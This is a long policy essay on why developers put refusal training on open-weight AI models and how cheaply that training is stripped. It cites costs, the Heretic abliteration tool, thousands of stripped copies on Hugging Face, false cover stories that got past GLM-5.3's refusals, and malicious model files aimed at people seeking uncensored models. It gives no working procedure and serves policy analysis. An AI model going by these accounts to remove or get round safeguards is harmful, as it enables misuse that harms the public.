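# What Safeguards on Open-Weight AI Models Are For: Protection, Liability or Signaling

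## Open weights, safeguards and three explanations

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and change it. Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and many smaller developers release models this way, usually after training them to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon or a fraud. People who have the weights can undo that training cheaply, so it is not obvious why developers do it. The refusal training may still protect people, protect the developer in court, or show regulators and customers that the developer is careful.

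### What publishing the weights changes

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the result of a very expensive training process for almost nothing. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, is a file of about 117 billion weights that takes up 60.8 gibibytes, roughly the size of a large video game. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. Running it takes a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller model needs only 16.

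Publishing a model's weights is one of several levels of access a developer can give. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) orders these levels from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs, which let a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers), to published weights, and then to weights, training data and code together. Some APIs also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples, but the developer keeps the weights. Open-weight models are often called "open source," but few fit that label. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive license and without their training code.

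With a closed model, every request passes through servers that the developer controls. The developer can check who its customers are, look for misuse, close accounts and change the model overnight. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that an update had made the model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which users download from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If a similar fault were found in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to use it.

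Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot recall or repair every copy, or monitor how they are used. Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but anyone who has stored a copy can still use it and upload it elsewhere. A correction reaches only the people who choose to install it, and those who want to exploit the fault will not. The developer also cannot see any traffic, because the model runs on other people's machines. OpenAI conceded most of this in the introduction to its model card, where it acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain the models after release and that it could not then add mitigations or revoke access.

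The same loss of control makes open weights useful. A clinic can adapt a model to its medical notes and keep the notes on its own computers, speakers of a language that large firms neglect can train a model for it, and researchers can study a near-frontier system without asking permission. The loss of control also spreads responsibility over several parties. The developer trains and releases the model, adapters modify it or build products on it, and hosts such as Hugging Face distribute the copies. Casper and colleagues note that when many parties, often in several countries, have handled a model, it is harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

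### Which safeguards a holder of the weights can ignore

Broadly, a safeguard is any measure a developer takes to make a model less useful for harm. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control the developer needs over the place where the model runs. Safeguards can limit what the model is able to do, shape how it behaves, screen its inputs and outputs from outside, or restrict who gets access. Open release removes the last two, because both need someone who controls how users reach the model. Five measures matter most for open-weight models, and how well they hold up after release varies widely.

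Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes it toward the kind they prefer. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, so every copy of the released model has it. Someone who holds the weights cannot ignore this tendency but can remove it by changing the weights or by altering the model's internal states as it runs. Clever prompts can also get around refusals, in closed models as well as open ones. Fine-tuning on harmless material sometimes weakens refusals too, so a developer who adapts a model may unintentionally release a less guarded version.

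Separate filters are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Developers of open-weight models sometimes publish such filters, either with a model or separately. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a recent one, Mistral's Shieldstral, which screens text and images against rules written in plain language. When a developer runs the filter on its own servers, it stands between the user and the model, but people who run the model on their own machines can leave the filter off. It is still useful to those who adapt the model and want a filter, such as a company building a customer-service product.

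License terms are even easier to ignore. OpenAI released gpt-oss with a usage policy under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive license, but nothing in the weights enforces either document. Such terms can deter an identifiable company with money to lose, but they do very little to deter an anonymous user whose breach the developer cannot detect.

Developers can also filter training data, removing hazardous material such as detailed texts on dangerous pathogens before the model learns from it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, reusing a filter it had built for GPT-4o. Someone who has the weights and wants the missing knowledge then has to add it to the model, which is a different kind of obstacle from a safeguard they can switch off. How well filtering holds up depends on the subject and on how thorough the filter is.

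In a staged release, a developer gives selected parties access to a model before publishing its weights. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A staged release no longer restricts anyone once the weights are public, so its value lies in what the developer learns and what defenders fix before then.

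A safeguard is removable if someone holding the weights can disable it with little money, time or skill and little loss of capability. It is durable if its designers meant it to stay effective after modification. Refusal training, as developers now practice it, is the standard removable safeguard. Many users don't have to remove it themselves, because they can download a copy that someone else has already stripped. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, put the number of such copies on Hugging Face in the thousands. A casual user gives up when the model refuses, while a determined user gets rid of the safeguard, whatever effort or loss of quality that involves.

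How much of a model's apparent safety is removable can be estimated. Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. Their estimate multiplies two rates:

E = a × c

Here *a* is the share of questions the model answers correctly on a test of hazardous knowledge, and *c* is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The gap is E after removal minus E before. For example, using invented figures, a model that answers 70% of the test correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests has E = 0.035. If removal raises compliance to 95%, E becomes 0.665 and the gap is 0.63. Refusal training changed only *c*, which a holder of the weights can change back. If data filtering had kept *a* down to 30%, the same removal would have raised E to only 0.285.

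The measure is a proxy based on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a model with no relevant knowledge scores about 25% by guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues say that a direct measurement, with realistic requests and expert answers, would be dangerous to publish. A small gap is also ambiguous, since a model that never had any safeguards has no gap. The gap shows how misleading the released version is about what the weights can do, not how dangerous the weights are.

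To assess the danger a model poses, a developer needs worst-case testing. Before release, it has a capable team modify the model as an adversary would, then measures what the modified version can do. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and published the work as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

### Why install something users can remove?

OpenAI knew that attackers could strip the safeguards from gpt-oss and said so, but trained it to refuse anyway. Part of the reason may be that a developer that also sells a closed model already has the filters and training methods, and can reuse them with little effort. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) also points out that RLHF began as a safety technique, and it has since become part of what makes a chatbot pleasant to use. But ease alone doesn't give developers a reason to add safeguards, and it doesn't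 explain why some do far more than others.

One explanation is that safeguards offer protection. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue that refusal training and similar methods keep ordinary users from stumbling on harmful output and deter casual misusers, but do nothing against an adversary who can write code or has a small budget. On this view, being removable does not make the safeguards a failure, because they were never meant to stop determined users. The argument relies on the observation that ordinary people use finished products rather than modify models. With open weights, the developer's refusals therefore reach most people only if the companies building on the model leave them in place.

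Legal cover is the reduction in a developer's exposure to lawsuits or penalties that comes from having installed a safeguard. The argument is that a person who deliberately defeats a safeguard becomes responsible for what follows. In legal terms, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains, that person's intervening act breaks the chain of causation between developer and harm. The paper adds that the developer might have to prove that its safeguards were sufficient, and it would allow the defense only when the attempt to defeat them was sophisticated. That condition is hard to meet if anyone can easily remove the safeguard. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also observes that liability gives commercial actors an incentive but does not affect non-commercial misuse.

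The remaining explanation is signaling. Regulators and customers cannot easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, so they judge by what they can see. A costly signal is an action that separates the two because a careless developer would find it too expensive to copy. An action that is cheap to copy does not separate them, though it may still impress. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes companies that present ordinary progress as safety progress by reporting safety metrics that merely rise with general capability. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models the general case, which it calls proxy compliance, in which firms supply visible evidence of responsibility when it costs less than real mitigation and enforcement depends on it.

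### Intention, function and effect

The question of what a safeguard is for can be about the developer's intention, the safeguard's function, or its effect. Its function is the benefit that keeps developers installing it year after year, and its effect is what happens because it is there. The three can easily differ. For example, engineers might train a model to refuse questions about poisons because they want to keep a troubled teenager safe, while their company pays for the work because business customers won't buy a model that might embarrass them. The teenager does get a refusal, but a criminal group downloads a copy with the refusals removed. In this case the intention was protection, the function is closer to signaling, and the effect is protection for some people and not for others. An explanation can also be right about function and wrong about effect, as it would be if developers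 kept refusal training to support a legal defense that courts then rejected.

Most of the usable evidence on open-weight safeguards concerns their function and effect, and the least concerns developers' intentions. Developers do publish their aims. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), for example, says that Thinking Machines Lab wants to put AI development in many hands and to widen access only as far as the evidence supports. Even if the company is sincere, this is weak evidence of its intentions, because a developer interested only in its reputation would publish much the same text. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* left companies' values out of its analysis because it was unclear how they would translate into decisions about research, and instead considered incentives such as reputation and regulation.

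Each explanation, taken as a claim about function, leads one to expect different conduct.

| If the aim is | Developers should | Effort should follow | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Test modified versions of the model before release | The severity of the possible harm | Much work on mild harms and none on what a stripped copy can do |
| Legal cover | Keep records of tests and warnings, and write usage terms | Exposure to lawsuits and penalties | The same effort where nobody can sue or fine them |
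| Signaling | Publish scores, policies and safety documents | What regulators and customers can see | Expensive work that the developer never discloses |

The three explanations can all hold at once. A single round of refusal training can turn away a casual user, give the developer's lawyers something to cite, and supply a reassuring figure for the model card. Worst-case testing is the conduct that most favors the protection explanation, but it also becomes a signal once the developer publishes it. Only conduct that one explanation predicts and another does not can distinguish them, and such conduct is limited.

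The available evidence gives the protection explanation mixed support. Casper and colleagues read the technical documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different developer. Six mentioned curating training data for safety, but only OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of adversarially modified versions. Thinking Machines Lab has since reported a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities for its Inkling models, so OpenAI is not alone in this practice. In support of the signaling explanation, *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* cites research on AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. That research found widespread partial compliance and reporting that doubled as marketing.

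However, this kind of evidence is skewed, because outside researchers, like regulators, see only what developers choose to show. Casper and colleagues warn that a safeguard missing from the documentation may still exist. Anyone surveying published documents will therefore find visible effort, whatever the motive. They won't see private testing that would support the protection explanation, or internal records that would support the legal cover explanation, at least until a lawsuit makes those records public.

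## What removal costs and how stripped copies spread

Outsiders can learn more about how hard a safeguard is to remove than about why a developer installed it, because anyone with the weights can try to remove it. The removal cost is the money, time and skill a user needs to get a model without its safeguards, plus the model quality lost. According to recent figures, all four are low for the first person to strip a model, and even lower for everyone who copies the result.

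### What the first remover pays

The most detailed cost figures are for GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai released in August 2026. Anthropic, which sells the closed Claude models, removed the safeguards from a copy while studying how well GLM-5.3 could carry out cyberattacks. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that the work took about 2,200 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI processor), or roughly $4,400 at $2 an hour. Anthropic estimated that a team with previous experience would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200, which suggests that inexperience added about $3,200. These sums exclude wages, but they are far below the millions of dollars that AI companies have spent on safeguards.

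Safeguards on smaller models take less effort to remove. In May 2026, the Financial Times published tests it had run with the AI safety group Alice, described in full in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Using Heretic, a free program on GitHub, the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The stripped model then answered a question about the lethal dose of a poison that the original had refused to discuss. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The ten-minute figure applies only to the Meta model, despite the headline. The tests showed that the models complied, but not that their answers were correct or went beyond what a search engine would have found.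 In terms of the safety gap, the tests measured *c*, the rate of compliance, not *a*, the model's hazardous knowledge.

The newspaper's staff could do this because others had already done the difficult part. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Philipp Emanuel Weidmann later wrote Heretic, which automates the removal of safeguards, so its users don't need to understand the research. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removal had once required more knowledge and persistence but was now "much easier for the average person."

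Removing the safeguards from Llama 3.3 took minutes. Stripped copies can also appear soon after a release. Weidmann says he stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, and modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days. Until someone posts a stripped copy, anyone who wants one has to make it, but for a popular model that period is very short.

The last possible drawback of removing safeguards is a loss of quality. Anthropic's stripped GLM-5.3 refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and Vonk reports no drop in its performance on science questions. Someone who uploaded another stripped GLM-5.3 claims that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, which is within Anthropic's range. Both have a reason to report that removal works well, since Anthropic sells a closed alternative and the uploader wants downloads. Science questions also test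 a narrow set of abilities and could miss damage to others, such as performance on long programming tasks. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that users lose much quality.

Getting past a refusal sometimes takes less effort than removing the safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. A false cover story in the prompt was enough in 64%, and using a stripped copy worked in 100%. Some determined users will therefore never remove the safeguards, though a stripped copy would save them from having to work around refusals each time.

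### One removal serves everyone

Suppose that stripping a model costs *F*, and that finding and downloading a copy someone else has stripped costs *s*. If *n* people each strip the model for themselves, they spend *nF* between them. If one person does the work and shares the result, the total is *F* + *ns*, and the average is:

F/n + s

As *n* grows, the first term shrinks toward zero. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models and that users had downloaded them 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 downloads per model. Spread over 3,700 downloads, even the $4,400 that Anthropic spent would come to about $1.20 per download. In practice, a remover who uploads a copy for free pays all of *F*, and everyone else pays only *s*.

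Users who can either strip a model themselves or download a stripped copy will choose whichever is cheaper, so the strength of the safeguard depends on how easily they can get an adequate copy. A stripped copy resembles what economists call a best-shot public good, which one person's effort is enough to supply to everybody. If a developer made removal ten times as expensive, many people would give up, but as long as one capable person still did the work and shared it, everyone else could get a copy as easily as before. The developer has to push the cost of removal, *F*, above what the most motivated sharer will spend, and some sharers are highly motivated. Weidmann, for instance, regards safety training as "censorship."

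Sharing stripped copies therefore weakens a safeguard more than removing it does. A criminal group that strips a model and keeps the copy to itself defeats the safeguard once, but doesn't make it easier for anyone else to do so. Stokel-Walker similarly distinguishes determined criminals, who could strip a model themselves, from people who offer stripped models to the public on a mass scale.

Anyone who downloads a model still needs a computer that can run it. According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 has around 744 billion parameters and needs a cluster of business-grade processors or a workstation with a great deal of memory. Its successor, GLM-5.3, needs data-center hardware. People who use the intact model need the same hardware, so this isn't strictly a cost of removing the safeguards. But it keeps the most capable stripped models away from people who have only a laptop, until someone else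 runs the model for them.

On August 31, 2026, within days of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, a start-up named Abliteration launched a stripped version as a commercial product, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports. (The company is named after the usual term for editing refusals out of a model's weights.) It markets the model for offensive cybersecurity work and for testing other AI systems, and says the model keeps the original's reasoning and programming ability. Customers of a hosted service like this need neither the skill to strip a model nor the hardware to run one, but the operator can control access. Abliteration says its models will not produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm, a limit that nobody could enforce on a downloaded copy.

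Other services may have no such limits. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicts an underground market in access to near-frontier open-weight models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords. This is plausible because the model is free and the seller's main expense would be computing power.

### Models and downloads

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as "abliterated," "uncensored" or "heretic," according to Stokel-Walker. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 3.3 million public model repositories on the site in November. The count is only a rough guide to the supply of stripped models, because it misses those that their uploaders didn't label and can include the same model several times, for example in versions compressed for smaller machines. It also doesn't measure how often the models are downloaded, which matters more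 than how many copies exist.

Weidmann's figure of 13 million downloads is therefore more informative, although it comes from the tool's own developer and covers only models made with Heretic. At the monthly rate that Casper and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120b, that model alone would reach 13 million in a little over four months. Heretic came out during 2025, so the stripped models took between five months and a year and a half to reach that total. Demand for them clearly extends beyond a few hobbyists. But the downloads can't be read as a count of people, because one person may try a dozen models and automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly. No one can tell from a download whether the person behind it wrote a crime novel, tested a company's defenses or planned a fraud.

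The risk of downloading a stranger's file also belongs in *s*. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of every public model repository on the site. The scan found five malicious repositories, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two contained a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer, and the other three tried to make AI agents fetch and run a script. At least four of the five had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, judging by the list in KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), so the attackers seem to have targeted people looking for stripped models. Four known cases among more than 6,500 stripped models is about one in 1,600 at most. That is unlikely to deter many people, and a cautious user can lower the risk further by choosing a copy that many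 others already use.

### Hosts as the remaining point of friction

Hosts are in the best position to raise *s* because it depends on how easily people can find a copy. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Because the rule is about a model's purpose, a model that merely lacks refusals doesn't obviously break it.

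In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a stripped GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "for offensive cyber." It left up another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader without those words, though users must accept conditions before downloading it. The name seems to have made the difference, but in November Stokel-Walker found the site still hosting a different GLM-5.3 derivative described as "built for offensive cybersecurity," whose creators claimed that it had generated working ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face didn't respond when asked why it had removed one model and not the others. If the company does go by labels, enforcement will do little to raise *s*, because uploaders can comply by choosing a less explicit name.

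GitHub, which hosts Heretic, has a similar policy. It told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. It allows source code that someone could use to develop malware, on the grounds that such code has educational value and benefits the security community. Heretic arguably matters more than any single stripped model on Hugging Face, because it saves work on thousands of models rather than one.

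People who publish stripped models and the tools for making them argue that removing a safeguard is not itself misuse. Weidmann says removal "turns a model into an answering machine." *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) also reports his claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries about mass distribution but accepts that such models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks.

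Weidmann is right that a person can strip a model without harming anyone, and even "offensive cybersecurity" includes legitimate work, since companies pay people to attack their systems and find weak points. But this mainly defends the person who strips the model. A host deciding whether to offer the copy to everyone has to consider how much harm a minority of bad users could do, even if most users are researchers. The harm is probably small for a model that writes fiction without refusing, but a small minority could do a lot of damage with one that can build working cyberattacks. Arditi, who says he feels "a bit torn," wants researchers to look for a middle path that lets people customize a model without removing nearly all of its restrictions. Hosts could also require proof of identity for the most capable stripped models, which would raise *s* for anonymous users and leave it almost unchanged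 for researchers.

Even a firm policy at one host would have limited reach. By November 29, 2026, two days after Düzgün's report, Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories. This was an easy case because nobody defended the files. But KIberblick found an identical copy of one of them, with 173 downloads, on Ollama, a service for downloading models and running them on one's own machine.

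### How AI agents change the skill component

AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, seem likely to reduce the need for skill further. Heretic and ready-made copies have already nearly eliminated it for popular models. An engineer's skill still matters when a model's design is too new for existing tools, when the model is so large that removal takes many processors working together, or when its developer has built in durable safeguards. If an agent could handle these jobs, people could pay for computing instead of needing the skill themselves. The $3,200 difference in cost between a first attempt and a practiced one should then shrink, because they would no longer need the practice.

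The evidence for this is indirect but fairly strong. In one of Anthropic's sessions, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known bug in the Chrome browser into a working chain of exploits. According to Vonk, this took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Attacking a browser is a different job from stripping a model, but both are long technical tasks with a clear test of success, which suits an agent that can keep trying until something works. The developer of a closed agent can train it to refuse to strip other models, and can watch for customers who ask. Neither obstacle applies to an agent that runs on a stripped open-weight model, so each capable model that someone strips could help strip the next.

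Agents change less for people who only want to download a copy, because *s* is already small. The remaining difficulty is mostly knowing which copy to trust, which version fits the machine, and how to get it running. An agent can do all of that for someone who would otherwise have given up.

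## Whom a removable safeguard protects

If anyone can quickly find a copy of a popular model with its refusal training removed, that training can stop only the people who won't look for one, though there are probably many of them. How much harm it prevents depends on how much harm these people would have done, compared with those who do get a copy.

### A threshold for giving up

Suppose a would-be misuser puts a value *v* on getting the model's help, and the intact model refuses. Besides stripping the model (*F*) or finding a stripped copy (*s*), the person can use a substitute at cost *u*, such as another model, a search engine or an accomplice. A misuser who weighs these costs will take the cheapest route if it is worth taking at all, so the safeguard stops that person only when:

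v < min(F, s, u)

If one of the three costs is close to zero, raising the other two achieves nothing.

Now imagine 1,000 misusers in three groups, with invented figures. The cheapest route is a stripped copy that costs 20.

| Number of misusers | Value of the misuse to each | Harm each would cause | Harm by the whole group | Does a cost of 20 stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 5 | 10 | 9,000 | Yes |
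| 95 | 200 | 100 | 9,500 | No |
| 5 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | No |

The safeguard stops 90% of the misusers but prevents only 1.7% of the harm (9,000 of 518,500 units). Without the five people in the bottom row, total harm falls to 18,500 units and the same safeguard prevents 49% of it. A developer who counted only the people turned away would report about 90% in both cases. If the safeguard were strengthened so that the cheapest route cost 250, it would stop 995 of the 1,000 people, all but those five, and still prevent less than 4% of the harm.

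The protection argument therefore depends on how harm is distributed among misusers and on whether those who most want to misuse a model would also do the most damage. The example assumes they would, but some people do terrible things on a whim. If ten of the 900 casual misusers would each have caused 10,000 units of harm instead of 10, the safeguard would prevent about 18% of all harm, even though it would not stop the five.

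A removable safeguard is also better at stopping occasional misuse than habitual misuse, because someone has to find a stripped copy only once. *v* should therefore cover everything that person plans to do with the copy. A fraudster who values each scam message at 5 won't put in effort worth 20 to write one message, but will to write a hundred.

### From harassment to biological weapons

For harassment, the easiest substitute for a model is often to do without AI. A person who wants to insult a former partner can type the insult, so *u* is practically zero, and a refusal keeps the model from taking part but doesn't prevent the message. A model is more useful to someone who wants hundreds of messages that seem to come from different people, but that person will use it repeatedly and so has more reason to look for a copy with the safeguards removed.

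Sexual deepfakes look more like the example without its last five people. Many perpetrators probably target one person or a few people they know, and a perpetrator who acts on impulse can still do the victim severe harm. Both points favor a safeguard that stops casual users. The weak point is again *u*, because apps made for creating sexual deepfakes already exist. A developer that trains its image model to refuse keeps that model from becoming another easy way to make them, but it can't remove the existing apps.

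Self-harm fits the protection argument best. The wish to self-harm may be brief, so even a small obstacle can delay someone until it passes, and the possible harm is very large. In the model's terms, *v* is low much of the time.

Cybercriminals range from petty fraudsters to organized extortion gangs. For an extortion gang, the $4,400 that Anthropic spent on stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 would be a minor business expense, and the gang could use the stripped model for every later attack. Refusals may still discourage a teenager curious about breaking into a school network. How much that matters depends on how much of the total damage people like that teenager cause.

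For biological weapons, nearly all the expected harm is in the bottom row of the table. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing such weapons. A novice lacks skill but may still be motivated. Someone who has spent months planning a mass killing is a determined user even if they know little biology, and they don't need any to download a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, so refusal training gives very little protection against them.

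Nobody can yet fill in the table for a real model. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but add that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited.

### People who are not looking for a way around

The threshold applies to people who want something the model refuses to give. Many of the people a refusal protects aren't trying to misuse anything. A child using a homework app may come across a dangerous subject, and an adult in distress may ask a shopping assistant about overdoses because it is already open. They don't compare *F* with *s* but get whatever behavior the product has by default, so the safeguard protects them even though an engineer could remove it in ten minutes.

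Some evidence suggests that weak obstacles help people in distress. In 1998 the United Kingdom limited how many tablets of certain painkillers a shop could sell in one pack, though anyone could get more by visiting another shop. Pink Sheet, a drug industry trade publication, describes a study that found a 30% reduction in hospital admissions for liver damage from acetaminophen (paracetamol) in the following years. Some people may have switched to ibuprofen, but the researchers found no evidence that this affected deaths, partly because ibuprofen is relatively safe in overdose. The study compared admissions over time, so it can't rule out other causes. If one chatbot refuses, a person can also open another in seconds, which is easier than going to a second shop.

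The largest group that a removable safeguard protects may be the people who use products from companies that adapt the model. Such a company could remove the safeguard at little expense, but a bank that wants a customer-service assistant has no reason to, and a public embarrassment would hurt it far more than the refusals do. Most of these companies can therefore keep the developer's default by doing nothing. This is the strongest part of the protection argument, because it does not require the safeguard to be hard to remove.

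Its weakness is that customers depend on someone else's decision to keep the safeguard in place. CNN (2020) reported a similar problem with medicines, citing a study of 4,496 calls to five American poison centers. More than half of the children under five who were poisoned by prescription pills had eaten them after an adult took the pills out of their child-resistant packaging because it was inconvenient. Someone who adapts a model can likewise remove its safeguards because the refusals are inconvenient, and customers usually have no way of knowing.

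It is hard to say how much use of open-weight models runs through products that keep the default safeguards. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs models for other businesses, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. Use through hosted services is clearly enormous, but the figure doesn't distinguish a children's tutor from a programming agent, or show whether the businesses kept the refusals, weakened them or added their own filters. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that people also run compressed models on their own computers, with programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. Nobody seems to have measured how use divides between hosted services and personal computers.

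### Evidence from bottle caps and painkillers

Economists have studied other safeguards that people can get around. In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. W. Kip Viscusi's *The Lulling Effect* (1984) compared poisoning rates among children under five before and after the rule and found no significant effect on aspirin poisonings (conclusion reprinted in Wichita Liberty, *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*). Poisonings from other painkillers rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980, and growing sales did not explain 47% of the increase. Viscusi attributed that part to the caps and estimated that they led to 3,500 additional poisonings a year.

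Viscusi argued that the caps lulled parents into taking less care. Some left the caps off because they were hard to open. Others became careless with medicines in general, including those without the new caps, an argument he repeated in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*. He found a similar pattern for prescription drugs and cleaning products.

Viscusi inferred the lulling effect from an unexplained change in a trend, which weakens his argument. If parents had begun to report more poisonings after 1972, the figures could have looked much the same, flat for aspirin and rising for the rest, even if the caps had worked. Child-resistant cigarette lighters, which the United States required from 1994, had a better outcome. Parents relaxed around those as well, but few young children could work them, and injuries fell.

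The difference between caps and lighters comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose a safeguard prevents a share *d* of the harm, but people's exposure to the danger grows by a share *g* because they feel safer. Harm is then (1 + g)(1 − d) times what it was, and the safeguard does good only if:

g < d/(1 − d)

In the example with 1,000 misusers, *d* was 1.7%, so a 1.8% increase in exposure would cancel the safeguard's benefit. Without the five most dangerous people, *d* was 49%, and exposure could almost double before the safeguard did net harm. With open weights, exposure could grow if a developer released a more capable model because it had trained the model to refuse, or if an adapter left out its own filter because it trusted the developer's. No one has measured either effect. But a removable safeguard prevents so little catastrophic misuse that even a small increase in exposure caused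 by overconfidence would do more harm than the safeguard prevents.

OxyContin, a strong prescription painkiller, provides better evidence. People misused it by crushing the pills, which releases twelve hours' worth of the drug at once. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve and stopped distributing the old one. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) used differences between US states to isolate the effect of this change. Any effect should have been largest in states where more people had been misusing the old pill. Before 2010, heroin deaths had followed nearly identical paths in states with high and low misuse, so a later divergence would point to the new pill.

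Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% nationally between 2010 and 2014. But heroin deaths began to rise faster in high-misuse states in the year after the pill's reformulation. Alpert and colleagues estimate that each percentage-point reduction in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, and that the reformulation may explain as much as 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

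Other researchers had objected that heroin use was already growing before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that deaths rose slightly from 2007, but point out that this cannot explain such a sharp break in 2010. They got similar results when they left out Florida, which was closing clinics that overprescribed opioids. Misuse of OxyContin, but not of painkillers in general, predicted the rise in heroin deaths.

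In the threshold model's terms, Purdue had raised *F* and *s*. Methods for defeating the new pill circulated online, but they probably took too much effort for most users, and the old pill was disappearing from pharmacies. The safeguard deterred tampering, but people still died at the same rate because *u*, the difficulty of switching to heroin, was low enough for users to switch.

Neither case closely matches AI. Addiction made OxyContin users unusually unwilling to stop misusing drugs. In a small survey that Alpert and colleagues cite, only 3% of the users who were asked how they responded to the new pill had stopped. Most people who want a chatbot to write something nasty have no such compulsion, so more of them are likely to give up. But open-weight safeguards are weaker than the comparison suggests in another way, because a pill's coating has to be defeated again for every pill, while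 a model's safeguards can be removed once and the result shared with everyone.

A safeguard's effect also depends on what misusers turn to instead. Heroin was more dangerous than the drug it replaced. A misuser who turns from a refusing model to a search engine probably gets less help, so the safeguard has done some good even though it didn't stop the misuse. But one who wants a single answer and downloads a copy without safeguards now has a model that will answer almost anything, which is closer to the heroin case.

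### How soon a substitute arrives

For the most capable models, *u* depends on how long it takes for something comparable to become available without effective safeguards. For cyberattacks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

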